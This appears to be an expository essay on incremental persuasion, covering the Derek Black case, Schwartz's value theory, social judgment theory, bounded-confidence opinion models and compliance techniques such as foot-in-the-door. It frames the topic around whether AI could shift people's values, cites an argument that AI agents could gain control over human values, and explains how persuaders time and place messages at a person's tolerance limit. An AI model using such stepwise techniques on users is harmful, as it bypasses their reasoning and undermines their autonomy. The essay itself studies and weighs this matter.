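# Incremental persuasion: how small steps can change a person's values, and whether AI could do it better than people

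## Values, attitudes and persuasion by small steps

Incremental persuasion means changing what someone thinks or cares about in a series of small steps, each starting from the position the last one produced. Parents, campaigners and salespeople sometimes do this. Psychologists have studied parts of the process since the 1960s, usually one step at a time. The subject is more pressing now that AI systems have long, repeated conversations with people. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has published an argument that AI agents could gain substantial control over human values without taking over the world.

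The case of R. Derek Black illustrates the process between two people. Black grew up in a leading family of American white nationalism and, by the start of college in 2010, was an international spokesperson for the movement and its presumed next leader. In *I Was a White Nationalist*, Black (2024) recalls that plenty of people had already called racism wrong and stupid, with no effect. A direct request to renounce the movement would almost certainly have failed.

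Instead, a Jewish student invited Black to Shabbat dinners, without much hope of convincing Black of anything. Through the dinners Black got to know Allison Gornik, a psychology student. In VICE's *How to Talk Someone Out of White Nationalism* (2018), Gornik says she first asked Black to explain the beliefs to her, then asked what each one rested on, how credible that basis was, and whether Black had looked at the counterarguments. Black would cite studies on race and IQ, and Gornik would respond with newer and better ones. In an interview that appears in Open Culture's *How a Liberal Arts Education Helped Derek Black* (2017), Black remembers giving up one argument at a time while feeling that "everything else is still there". This went on for a year or two. Gornik thinks Black wanted to be a person who followed logic, so dropping the weakest two per cent of the case seemed to improve the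 rest, which only works until most of the arguments have gone.

These are two people's memories of a single case, and the arguments were not the only influence. Students were protesting against Black's presence on campus. Black also gives great weight to friendships with people the ideology harmed, and doubts that the evidence would have been considered without those friendships. It is impossible to tell how much of the change came from the step-by-step arguments.

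### Beliefs, attitudes and values

It also matters whether Black's beliefs, attitudes or values changed. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as Black's early conviction that race predicts IQ. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular person, policy or other thing, such as Black's support for racial separation. A value is a broad goal, such as security or achievement, that a person ranks against other goals and uses to make choices across many situations.

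This account of values comes largely from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*. He treats values as beliefs, bound up with emotion, about which goals are worth pursuing. Values differ from attitudes most clearly in that people rank them. Someone can have favourable attitudes to a hundred things without ranking them, but the importance of a value lies in what a person will give up for it.

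By that standard, Black's values may not have changed at all. Black arrived at college with the self-image of someone who followed evidence and did not reject people for who they were. Black may have kept those values and dropped the beliefs and attitudes that conflicted with them. But leaving the community that had provided safety and belonging could also mean that Black now ranked loyalty and tradition lower than before. Nobody measured Black's values before or after the change, so neither interpretation can be confirmed.

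An attitude can be related to several values, and it can change without any of them changing. Schwartz cites the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people rated how much they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who gave more weight to tradition and conformity tended to agree less, and people who gave more weight to universalism and hedonism tended to agree more. But a persuader might change this attitude without changing how a person ranks those values, for instance by convincing a traditional person that gay couples can uphold family life.

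Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, which he arranges in a circle. Neighbours on the circle have similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. The ten fall into four higher-order groups:

| Higher-order group | Basic values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) | Self-enhancement |
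| Self-enhancement | Power, achievement | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |

Hedonism, the tenth value, sits between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports that samples from 67 nations support the overall structure, although people differ considerably in which values they put first.

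The oppositions arise when people act. Time and effort spent on one's own success often can't be spent helping someone else, so achievement conflicts with benevolence. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, point out that this limit applies to a single act. A person can care about both success and kindness and pursue them at different times. The circle still implies that a value rarely moves up the ranking alone. If someone comes to put more weight on ambition, the theory predicts that concern for others will lose relative weight, even if nobody has argued against it.

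### How researchers measure a change in values

The main instrument is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR), described in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021). Respondents read 57 one-sentence portraits of other people and rate how much each person resembles them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". A portrait representing hedonism might read "It is important to her to have a good time". The format depends on people being able to recognise their own values in someone else, even if they could never have listed them. The questionnaire has three portraits for each of 19 values. The original list had ten values, but later research found that people reliably make finer distinctions. Universalism, for example, divides into tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and care for nature.

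The questionnaire works reasonably well across cultures. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested it on 53,472 people in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups.

A person's priorities depend on how they rate each goal relative to the others, so raw ratings alone don't show them. Suppose two people both rate achievement at 5 on a scale from 1 to 6, but one averages 4 across the whole questionnaire and the other gives everything a 5. Only the first puts achievement ahead of other goals. Researchers therefore subtract each person's average from their scores, which is called centring. The first person then scores +1 for achievement and the second scores 0.

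Because centred scores must balance around zero, a higher score for one value lowers the scores for the others. A reported fall in benevolence may mean that the person cares less about friends and family, or that they care as much as before but now care more about success. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) therefore also report uncentred averages in *Deflecting the Value Compass*.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's underlying hierarchy of values, which usually changes gradually over years, from value priorities, the weight that different values carry during a particular judgement. (Schwartz uses "value priorities" for the lasting order too.) Skimina and colleagues make much the same distinction between value traits, which are important to a person in general, and value states, which are important at one moment and depend partly on cues in the situation.

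Suppose someone who has ranked family above career for twenty years spends an afternoon with an enthusiastic headhunter. That evening, career advancement may matter more to them than usual. A questionnaire would detect this, but to learn whether the person's lasting ranking had changed, researchers would have to measure again after a delay, preferably in a setting unrelated to jobs. Even a temporary shift can do harm, because a contract signed that evening would still be in force after the person's usual priorities returned.

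Cohen's *d* is one of two measures researchers usually use for the size of such changes. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. This makes results from different questionnaires roughly comparable. Rahman and colleagues use a close relative, Glass's *d*. On their scale, which sets personal values against social ones, people's starting scores have a standard deviation of about 0.84 points, so a difference of 0.43 points gives a *d* of about 0.51. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group scores above about 69 per cent of the lower group.

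Because *d* compares group averages, the same value can result from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way. The difference matters for incremental persuasion because those few people may be the most open to another step.

The correlation *r* measures how closely two things go together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to +1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that the other statistically accounts for, so an *r* of 0.3 corresponds to 9 per cent. It is not possible to tell from a correlation alone which caused the other, or whether something else caused both.

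### What counts as incremental persuasion

Incremental persuasion is a directed series of small attempts to influence someone, each chosen to suit the position the person holds after the previous one. "Directed" means that someone is aiming at a change, but it does not require a detailed plan. Gornik thought from the start that Black was wrong, but she did not know the arguments and had to read the literature as they went along.

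The definition excludes several things that can look similar from outside. A single strong appeal, such as a speech urging Black to renounce the movement, seeks the whole change at once. Repetition presents the same message to the same person many times. A voter who sees one advertisement twenty times may well come to believe it, but the twentieth showing does not depend on what the nineteenth achieved. Outward compliance is a change in behaviour without a change of mind, as when an employee learns to praise the company's mission in meetings but privately thinks it is nonsense. Drift is gradual change that no one has planned. A person who moves to a new city and adopts the neighbours' politics over ten years has drifted, even if their views change more than Black's did.

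A teacher who builds each lesson in long division on what the class learned from the last one is working in steps, but this is instruction rather than persuasion. The definition starts to apply when the teacher wants the pupils to care about something. For example, a teacher who leads a class through harder and harder cases, hoping they will come to value tolerance, is practising incremental persuasion, and the parents may well approve.

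A therapist treating a fear of flying may have the client look at pictures of aircraft, then visit an airport, then take a short flight, moving on only when the client can cope. This fits the definition if each step includes persuading the client to try something harder. But the client has chosen the goal and can see all the steps in advance, neither of which is usual in the other cases.

A salesperson who suggests a test drive and chooses the next offer based on the customer's reaction is persuading incrementally, but reciting the same script to every customer is not incremental persuasion, even if the script has ten stages. Both approaches probably lead to a purchase and a warmer attitude to a car, while leaving the customer's values largely unchanged.

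Extremist recruitment comes closest to what people fear. In *Tailored Online Interventions*, Berger (2015) studied how supporters of the Islamic State approached Americans and Europeans on social media. They often began by answering questions in a friendly way and waiting for an opening. They then made themselves available at all hours, encouraged the target to distrust outsiders, and moved the conversation to private channels. At some point they tried to identify the action the target was most likely to take and encouraged it, whether that was posting propaganda, travelling to Islamic State territory or carrying out an attack at home.

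Even here the pattern is far from universal. Berger notes that some people turned up already radical and asked for private contact at once, and that most of those who posted in support of the group would never act. According to *Evidence of Psychological Manipulation in the Process of Violent Radicalization*, some researchers give recruiters a minimal role in radicalization generally and others a central one, and there seems to be evidence for both views. *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026) lists a "slippery slope" of participation in illegal political activity as only one of its twelve mechanisms. In the interview *Not All Terrorists Follow the Same Radicalization Path*, Clark McCauley also rejects the image of a staircase, because people can skip levels in either direction. Someone who radicalizes by small steps with no one steering has drifted,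 in the terms above, however bad the result.

The definition covers both the patient therapist and the terrorist recruiter, so it is not enough to determine whether a given case is manipulation. That depends on whether the influence gives people reasons they can assess or bypasses their reasoning.

### Four conditions for the route to work

Small steps can change someone's values only if the person accepts the steps, the resulting shifts last and add up, and the change reaches values. If any of these conditions fails, the process stops or has a much smaller effect.

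A person can be likely to accept each step in a long series but unlikely to accept all of them. If the chance of accepting each step is 90 per cent, and the chances are independent, the probability of accepting ten in a row is about 35 per cent. A refusal need not be final, though, because a persuader with time can wait or come back with a smaller request.

Each shift must also last until the next attempt. If Black had returned to the old view of IQ after every conversation, Gornik would have been repeating the same argument for two years. A persuader who talks to someone every day can therefore work with shifts that fade too quickly to help one who visits once a month.

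Even lasting shifts may not add up to a larger change. They may concern unrelated matters, or the person may resist more once they see where the shifts are leading. Black's concessions accumulated partly because the arguments all supported the same conclusion, and each one Black gave up left that conclusion more dependent on the others.

The condition most easily taken for granted is that the persuasion changes a person's values. A long, successful series of small steps may change only an opinion about one policy, or shift priorities only for an afternoon. To show a change in values, a researcher would need to find that the person still ranked their values differently months later, and that the new ranking guided their choices on subjects the persuader never raised.

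## Why a small step is accepted when a large one is refused

People told R. Derek Black for years that white nationalism was wrong, and it made no difference, but Black did concede points in conversations about one study at a time. Social judgment theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland developed in the 1950s, would explain this by how far each message was from Black's own views. According to the theory, people compare a message with the position they already hold, then consider it if it is close and dismiss it if it is too far away.

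### What people will put up with

Someone who wants a 30 mph speed limit in town might also accept 25, have no view on 20, and think a ban on cars absurd. Most attitude scales would give this person a single score. Sherif objects in *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes* that two people who favour the same position can differ in which others they will tolerate. The positions a person finds acceptable, including the one they like best, form their latitude of acceptance. Those they object to form their latitude of rejection, and the rest form their latitude of non-commitment. On this theory, a campaigner who wants to ban cars would do better to start by talking about 25 or 20.

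Sherif and his collaborators measured these zones in the month before the 1956 US presidential election. They gave 406 students nine statements, ranging from the claim that a Republican victory was absolutely essential to the same claim about the Democrats. The middle statement was that it was hard to decide. Students marked the statement they found most acceptable and any others they could accept. They also marked the one they found most objectionable and any others they objected to, and they could leave statements unmarked. The great majority of students with strong party positions rejected more statements than they accepted. Moderates showed no such clear pattern.

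According to the theory, people also misjudge how far a message is from their own position. They tend to see a nearby message as closer than it is (assimilation), which makes them easier to influence. They see a distant message as even further away (contrast). The distant message irritates them and may leave them more uncompromising than before. Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, give the example of someone who expects peaceful atomic power within five years. If told that experts expect it to take at least ten, this person might move to six or seven.

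How much room a persuader has also depends on how much the person cares. Sherif, Kelly and colleagues, in *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, report a comparison of two small groups of Indian students in the United States. Ten were publicly committed nationalists. The other ten also thought well of India but took no part in Indian affairs. Each student sorted 50 statements about the country:

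| Average number of statements | Committed nationalists | Less involved students |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16.0 | 21.9 |
| Neither accepted nor rejected | 3.7 | 13.2 |
| Rejected | 30.3 | 14.9 |

The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. So the usual summary, that involved people accept less, is incomplete. There were almost no positions the nationalists were neutral about. If a persuader goes slightly too far with an indifferent person, the message probably argues for something that person has no opinion about, whereas a committed person is likely to refuse it.

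People with moderate positions can also be closed-minded. Sherif and colleagues cite research on the 1966 Senate campaign in Texas, in which politically active people rejected many positions even when they were undecided or lukewarm about the candidates. Inactive people with similar views were mostly non-committal. Since people usually care more about their values than about a particular policy, a persuader who wants to change values probably has little room for error.

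### Does asking for more produce less change?

If the theory is right, a message should become less effective once it is far enough from the listener's position. Two 1957 experiments, both involving Hovland, gave opposite results.

Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Sherif tested persuasion on the prohibition of alcohol, about which many people in the dry states where they worked had strong feelings. *Communicator-Credibility and Communication-Discrepancy as Determinants of Opinion Change* (Choo, 1960) describes the study in a review of earlier work. People heard a message from a neutral or anonymous source. Those whose own position was close to the message tended to think it was even closer, and those whose position was far from it tended to think it was more extreme than it was. Opinions changed less when the distance was large. Choo's summary and Sherif's own brief account give the direction of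 these results but no figures, so they don't show how steeply opinion change fell with distance.

Hovland and Henry Pritzker instead found that asking for more change produced more change. Choo is again the source for what they did:

| | Hovland, Harvey and Sherif | Hovland and Pritzker |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Prohibition, in dry states | Less important topics, such as electricity from atomic power and compulsory voting |
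| Source of the message | Neutral or anonymous | Authoritative |
| What determined the distance | The positions people already held | The experimenters, independently of people's starting positions |
| Effect of greater distance | Less change | More change |

The credibility of the source could explain part of the difference. When an unknown speaker makes a claim that seems outrageous, the easiest response is to decide that the speaker is biased. A recognised expert is harder to dismiss this way, so the listener has more reason to change their view. Choo therefore expected larger demands to work better than smaller ones when the source was highly credible, but thought the result could go either way when the source had low credibility.

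Involvement could explain the rest, since atomic electricity is central to few people's identities. But in another experiment in Choo's review, Philip Zimbardo made people feel involved and still found that greater distance produced more change. However, the source was a close friend, the issue was fairly neutral, and people felt involved because of what their answers would lead to, rather than any particular attachment to the issue.

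The prohibition study also has a design problem. The people furthest from the message often had the strongest views, and such people may be harder to move with any message. Choo points out that they may have differed from the moderates in other ways too. Hovland and Pritzker avoided this problem by varying the distance themselves, so their evidence is better on this point.

Later studies gave conflicting results. Sherif, in *On the Relevance of Social Psychology*, discusses a review that found some experiments in which attitudes changed more the further the message was from a person's own view, and others in which change peaked at a moderate distance and then fell. He thinks differences in topic, communicator and situation explain most of the contradiction. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a distant message succeeds, a defender can say it fell within the latitude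 of acceptance. A fair test would measure each person's latitudes first and then predict which messages will fail.

Small steps may still be useful despite Hovland and Pritzker's result. Suppose someone moves 10 points when asked to move 50, and 4 points when asked to move 10. If the persuader has only one chance, the large request works better. With five chances, small requests could move the person 20 points if the gains add up. But the persuader could also repeat the large request, so a series of small steps should be compared with an equally long series of large ones.

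### Gradual persuasion in practice

Harvey and J. Rutherford compared the two approaches directly in *Gradual and Absolute Approaches to Attitude Change* (1958). Detailed accounts of their results are hard to find, and the title alone isn't enough to support a conclusion.

Jacobo Varela, a Uruguayan engineer who turned to applied psychology, made the same idea into a practical method, which he called successive approximations and described in *Psychological Solutions to Social Problems* (1971). He first found out which statements on a subject a person accepted, which they rejected, and how strongly. He then started with the mildest of the rejected statements and tried to win agreement to each one before raising the next. His published examples are mainly his own cases and have no comparison group, so they can't show whether a direct request would have worked as well.

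### A model with a cut-off

Bounded-confidence models turn the latitude of acceptance into a mathematical rule. According to *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007), Ulrich Krause and Rainer Hegselmann presented one such model in 2000, and Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues independently presented another that year. Both models represent an opinion as a number on a line and assume that people ignore opinions too far from their own.

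In Deffuant's version, two people meet at a time. If their opinions, *x* and *x′*, differ by less than a threshold *u*, each moves part of the way towards the other:

new *x* = *x* + *μ*(*x′* − *x*)

In *From anti-conformism to extremism* (2015), two people whose opinions differ by no more than *u* each close a share *μ* of the gap, where *μ* is between 0 and 0.5. If the difference is greater than *u*, neither moves. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each person instead takes the average of all the opinions within *ε* of their own, including their own. *Cross-Issue Solidarity and Truth Convergence in Opinion Dynamics* (2017) builds on this version to represent social judgment theory, and calls *ε* the latitude of acceptance.

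The models leave out the theory's zone of non-commitment. A distant message also has no effect in them, whereas Sherif thought it might push people the other way. The threshold can vary, though. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, 2026) gives each person separate limits above and below their own opinion, so someone can be open to a slightly more liberal view but closed to a slightly more conservative one.

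There isn't much evidence that people follow such rules. *Person-to-person opinion dynamics* (2022) notes a shortage of experiments in the field and reports one, an online game that tested a different model of opinion change. The model predicted people's shifts reasonably well when two players had similar opinions. When their opinions were far apart, the shifts looked more like choices between separate options than gradual adjustments. This fits with people treating near and far opinions differently, but it does not support the rule that they ignore opinions beyond a cut-off.

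### From 0 to 85 in nineteen steps

Suppose opinions on some question run from 0 to 100, and a persuader wants to move a person from 0 to 100. The person ignores any message more than 15 points from their current opinion, and moves 30 per cent of the way towards any other message.

Stating the goal directly has no effect, even if the persuader repeats it a thousand times, because 100 is far outside the person's limit. But a message at 15 moves the person to 4.5, and a second message at 19.5 then moves them to 9. Each further message placed 15 points ahead of the person adds another 4.5. After 19 messages the person is at 85.5, only 14.5 points from 100, so a message stating the real goal can now move them. Three messages at 100 would then bring them to about 95.

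The result depends heavily on the limit and on where the persuader places the messages:

| Person's limit | Where the persuader places each message | Messages needed to pass 85 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | At 100 | Never gets there |
| 15 points | 16 points ahead | Never gets there |
| 15 points | 15 points ahead | 19 |
| 15 points | 5 points ahead | 57 |
| 10 points | 10 points ahead | 29 |
| None | At 100 | 6 |

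The last row describes someone who moves 30 per cent of the way towards every message, however distant. The persuader should ask that person for everything at once. Hovland and Pritzker's participants seem to have been more like this, at least over the distances in their experiment. Small steps are worth the extra time only when a large demand would fall outside the limit.

Being too cautious is also inefficient, as the row with messages 5 points ahead shows. A message works best exactly at the person's limit, but one point beyond it the message achieves nothing, and in real life it may do harm. A persuader who does not know the limit would have to leave a margin or learn from the person's reactions.

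The example makes several generous assumptions. Above all, it assumes that none of the change in the person's view fades between messages. It also assumes that the limit moves with the person, so that someone at 45 tolerates a message at 60 as readily as they once tolerated one at 15. The election study gives some reason to doubt this. Moderates tended to reject less than partisans did, so the largest acceptable step might grow in the middle of the scale and shrink again near the far end. Finally, the example assumes that the person never notices that the messages all push in the same direction.

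### Persuading a group

In most bounded-confidence models, everyone says what they think. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) adds a persuader who can state any opinion, whether or not they believe it. In the paper's test case, the campaign problem, eleven voters start with opinions evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and listen only to opinions within 0.15 of their own. The persuader sends one message per round and tries to get as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625 by a set date.

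Three voters are there at the start. With the best messages the researchers found, the persuader can raise that to six after five rounds, eight after seven and all eleven after ten. The researchers also prove that a persuader with enough rounds can always convince everyone, if all the voters and the target are far enough from the ends of the scale. In the campaigns they could prove were the best possible, the early messages lay exactly at the limit of some voter's tolerance, as in the nineteen-step example.

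A group is much harder to plan for than one person because the voters also influence one another. The researchers saw no pattern in the best campaigns, and a search method that improves random plans by trial and error never convinced more than nine voters. More time did not always help. In one randomly generated case, the best campaign they found won five voters when the vote came after two rounds, but only three voters when it came after three rounds.

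Agreement within a group also slows persuasion. When *n* people share the same opinion and all hear a message at the edge of their tolerance *ε*, each moves by *ε*/(*n* + 1). With a tolerance of 15 points, someone on their own moves 7.5 points, but each member of a group of eleven moves only 1.25, because they also average in the other ten. If real people behave at all like this, a persuader would do better to talk to someone alone, and it may have mattered that Black was away at college.

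Hegselmann and colleagues call their voters an artificial society and do not claim that the results carry over to real campaigns. They also discuss the ethics of a persuader who chooses each statement purely for its effect while the voters take it as sincere. One possible rule would allow persuaders to state only opinions close to their own, but then someone whose own opinion was 100 would have nothing useful to say to a person at 0.

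In practice an honest persuader can also argue for a smaller claim that they believe, or argue from the other person's assumptions and say that they are doing so. Gornik could argue that a particular study was weak and leave the larger conclusion for later, without having to pretend to be a moderate white nationalist.

### When the large request comes first

The door-in-the-face technique seems to contradict this. The persuader starts with a request so large that almost everyone refuses it, then makes a smaller one. If social judgment theory is right, the first request should irritate people and make them less willing to agree to anything else.

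In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues ran an experiment with 72 students at Arizona State University. Confederates asked some of the students to volunteer in a juvenile detention centre every week for two years and, after they refused, to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 17 per cent of students who were asked only about the trip. Oliver Genschow's team repeated the experiment with 410 people in Cologne and found almost the same pattern, as he describes in a piece for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, the original study's entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists only Genschow's so far.

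Social judgment theory could still explain the result, because two years of volunteering may make a zoo trip look small. Choo cites an experiment that found this kind of shift, in which people who had read an extreme statement judged a later speaker to be less extreme. Cialdini's team tested the explanation by describing the large request to a third group of students but asking them to do only the small one. A quarter agreed, which is not far above 17 per cent. If the groups were equal in size, the difference is about two people.

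Cialdini's explanation is reciprocity. The persuader appears to have given something up, so the other person feels they should do the same. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) illustrate the idea with the comic strip *Blondie*. Blondie asks Dagwood whether she can keep a hat, a dress and shoes. When he refuses, she asks to keep only the hat, which was all she had wanted. But as they point out, her second request both costs Dagwood less and looks like a personal concession.

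If reciprocity is responsible, the technique should fail when someone else makes the smaller request. *To comply or not comply* (1975) reports an experiment in which people received a large request, and then a different organisation asked them to answer 30 questions. Of these people, 22 per cent agreed, compared with 33 per cent of those who had received no earlier request. Without a concession to return, the large request seems to have put people off, much as social judgment theory would predict. The technique's effect may also fade quickly. In a restaurant experiment, customers who had just turned down dessert were more likely to order tea or coffee if the waitress offered it at once, but not if she waited three minutes.

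Door-in-the-face therefore shows that a persuader need not always start small. Studies comparing it with the foot-in-the-door effect, in which a small request comes first, have found that the two work about equally well. But door-in-the-face wins agreement to one favour, usually within minutes. A student who agrees to go to the zoo may still think the same about young offenders and about how much time people owe to strangers. Social judgment theory, by contrast, is about which positions a person will consider. A persuader who wants to change someone's mind over several months can't rely on a feeling of obligation that may soon fade.

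## How agreeing to one step affects the next

Accepting one step may change how likely a person is to accept the next. Suppose a person has a 90 per cent chance of accepting each of ten steps. If the steps don't affect one another, the person will accept all ten about 35 per cent of the time. If accepting the first step raises the chance of accepting each later one to 95 per cent, that figure rises to about 57 per cent. If the person instead feels that they have done enough after the first step, and the chance for each later one falls to 85 per cent, the figure drops to about 21 per cent.

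Some people are more obliging than others, so people who agree to one request are more likely to agree to another even if the first didn't change them. A persuader can therefore use a small request to find the obliging people. To test whether the small request changes people, an experimenter has to choose at random who hears it, then compare how often the two groups agree to a large request, counting everyone who heard the small one, including those who refused it.

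### The survey and the lawn sign

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser made this comparison twice in Palo Alto, California, and published the results in 1966. In the first experiment, a caller from the "California Consumers' Group" telephoned women at home and asked them to answer a few questions about household soaps. Three days later he called again with a much larger request, asking each woman to let five or six men spend two hours in her home counting and classifying her household products.

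Each group had 36 women. One group was first asked to take a survey, and the women who agreed answered its questions. In that group, 19 women (52.8 per cent) later agreed to the inspection, compared with 8 (22.2 per cent) in the group that had received no earlier request.

Two other groups helped narrow down the cause. In one, the caller asked the women to take part in the survey, but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents and did not ask them the questions. Twelve of the women in this group (33.3 per cent) later agreed to the inspection. In the other, he described his organisation and the survey without asking for anything, and 10 (27.8 per cent) later agreed, so knowing the caller made little difference. Answering the questions may have mattered more than just agreeing to answer them, but in groups this small the difference between 19 and 12 could be due to chance.

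Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the 1966 paper, points out that only about two thirds of the women agreed to the survey. None of those who refused it later agreed to the inspection. So roughly 19 of the 24 women who agreed to the survey and answered the questions, or about 80 per cent, also agreed to the inspection. That figure exaggerates the effect because it leaves out the least cooperative women, while the group asked only for the inspection still includes them. The fair comparison is still 52.8 per cent of all the women first asked to do the survey against 22.2 per cent of those asked only for the inspection.

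The second experiment tested whether the two requests had to be related. Freedman and Fraser's assistants went door to door, making one of four small requests at each house. Two weeks later, different people, who did not know what each household had heard, asked residents to put up a safe-driving sign in the front garden for a week or more. The sign was badly lettered and big enough to hide much of the house.

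| First request | Same cause as the large sign? | Same kind of task? | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display a small safe-driving sign | Yes | Yes | 76.0% (19 of 25) |
| Sign a petition for safe driving | Yes | No | 47.8% (11 of 23) |
| Display a small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | No | Yes | 47.6% (10 of 21) |
| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | No | No | 47.4% (9 of 19) |
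| None | – | – | 16.7% (4 of 24) |

The fourth row is surprising because a petition about scenery has nothing to do with road safety, and signing one is unlike displaying a sign. Nearly half of the people in that group still agreed to the large sign, compared with one in six of those who had heard no earlier request. Freedman and Fraser thought that someone who agrees to a small request may become, in their own eyes, "the kind of person who does this sort of thing".

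### How large the effect is

Later studies found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), in which James Dillard and colleagues combined the research, found an average correlation of 0.17 between hearing a small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. If about half of all the people in a study agree to the large request, that means roughly 58 per cent of those who heard the small request first agree, compared with 42 per cent of those who didn't. The correlation was about 0.32 in Freedman and Fraser's survey experiment and about 0.59 in the best condition of the lawn-sign experiment.

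Dillard and colleagues also found that the technique needs a prosocial topic, such as a charity or a public cause. This may limit its use in selling, but a persuader who wants to change someone's values can often describe each step as a good cause. Unlike door-in-the-face, the technique's effect did not depend on the time between requests.

Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household-products experiment in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (2020). In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and people had become less willing to agree in general. First requests may still work in other situations. If hardly anyone today would let a group of men they don't know search their home, the inspection may be so far outside people's latitude of acceptance that no first request would help.

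### Why the first yes might matter

Daryl Bem's self-perception theory fits Freedman and Fraser's explanation. Bem argued that people often work out their attitudes from their behaviour, much as an outsider would. A woman who answers a stranger's questions may conclude that she is helpful, and then agree when someone asks for more.

If Bem is right, refusing one request should make people less likely to agree to the next. The experiment in *To comply or not comply* fits this prediction, because a large first request made people less willing to answer a later survey. Of those first asked to answer only 8 questions, 52 per cent agreed to the later survey, compared with 33 per cent of those with no earlier request. Social judgment theory can explain why a huge request puts people off, but self-perception explains both the decrease and the increase.

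The theory also predicts that the effect doesn't depend on wanting to please a particular person. In *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001), researchers invited 1,008 people from e-mail lists to visit a charity's website. Some visitors saw a request for a donation straight away, while others first saw a request to sign a petition. The petition made people more likely to agree to the final request, although no one asked them in person.

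Other predictions have less support. A demanding first task should reveal more about a person than an easy one, so it should have a larger effect, but Dillard and colleagues found no such relationship. An incentive should weaken the effect, because people can attribute their behaviour to the reward. This prediction is better supported, since the technique's effect did depend on whether the first request came with an incentive.

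A second explanation is commitment. Once people have made a decision, they feel bound by it, even if the terms get worse. Salespeople exploit this with the low-ball technique, which *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) describes as getting agreement to a request and then raising the cost. In a 1978 experiment by Robert Cialdini and colleagues, 31 per cent of students agreed to take part in a study when the caller said at the start that it began at seven in the morning. When the caller mentioned the time only after they had agreed, 56 per cent stuck to their decision.

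Commitment explains why someone goes through with a particular plan, but it is less useful for explaining why signing a petition about scenery would make people agree, two weeks later, to display a road-safety sign for a stranger.

People who say yes may also lose their excuse for saying no. Many people have a stock reason for turning strangers away, such as "I never do surveys". After doing one survey, they can't use that reason and have to find an objection to the new request itself. The more similar the two requests are, the harder this is. This would help explain why the small safe-driving sign worked best in the lawn-sign experiment. It also implies that people will stop agreeing when a request gives them a new reason to object.

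But a first favour can also give people an excuse to refuse the next one, because they can say that they have already helped. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied who made the second, larger request and when. Hearing the small request first made people more likely to agree if a different person made the second request, or if the same person waited two days. But when the same person asked again immediately, people were less likely to agree than those who had heard only the large request. This exception is important because incremental persuasion usually involves one persuader who comes back repeatedly. That persuader may need to leave some time between steps, even if the person is willing to keep talking.

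In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (1999), Jerry Burger argues that all these processes can operate at once, along with others such as conformity and resistance to pressure. He uses their combined effects to explain why the technique fails as well as why it works. His account is probably closer to the truth than one based on a single process, but it makes the outcome of a new case hard to predict.

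Which explanation is right matters to a persuader who wants to change values. Someone who now sees themselves as generous may act generously in situations the persuader never mentioned, while someone who has only run out of excuses may do what the persuader wants without any change in what they care about.

### Acting against one's own views

In most foot-in-the-door experiments, the first step, such as showing support for safe driving, doesn't conflict with anything the person believes. But incremental persuasion often requires people to say or do something they disagree with, at least slightly. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts, such as "I think this is wrong" and "I have just argued for it". Since they can't undo what they said or did, they may change their beliefs to match it.

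Festinger and James Carlsmith tested this in 1959. Students spent an hour on very dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenters then paid some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to +5, students who hadn't lied rated the tasks at −0.45 on average. The average was −0.05 for those who lied for $20 and +1.35 for those who lied for $1. The usual interpretation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the students who got $1 came to believe that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

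Later researchers usually varied freedom of choice instead of money. They asked students to write in favour of a position they opposed, and reminded only some of them that they could refuse. Those who felt free to refuse should change their attitudes more, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested whether students who choose to write an essay against their own views change their attitudes more than students who are told to write it. The study had 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries, and in most places the essay argued for higher tuition fees. Students given a choice felt freer to refuse, rating their freedom at 6.5 out of 9 compared with 4.4 for the others. But support for the policy rose by almost the same amount in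 both groups, 1.00 point with a choice and 0.97 points without one.

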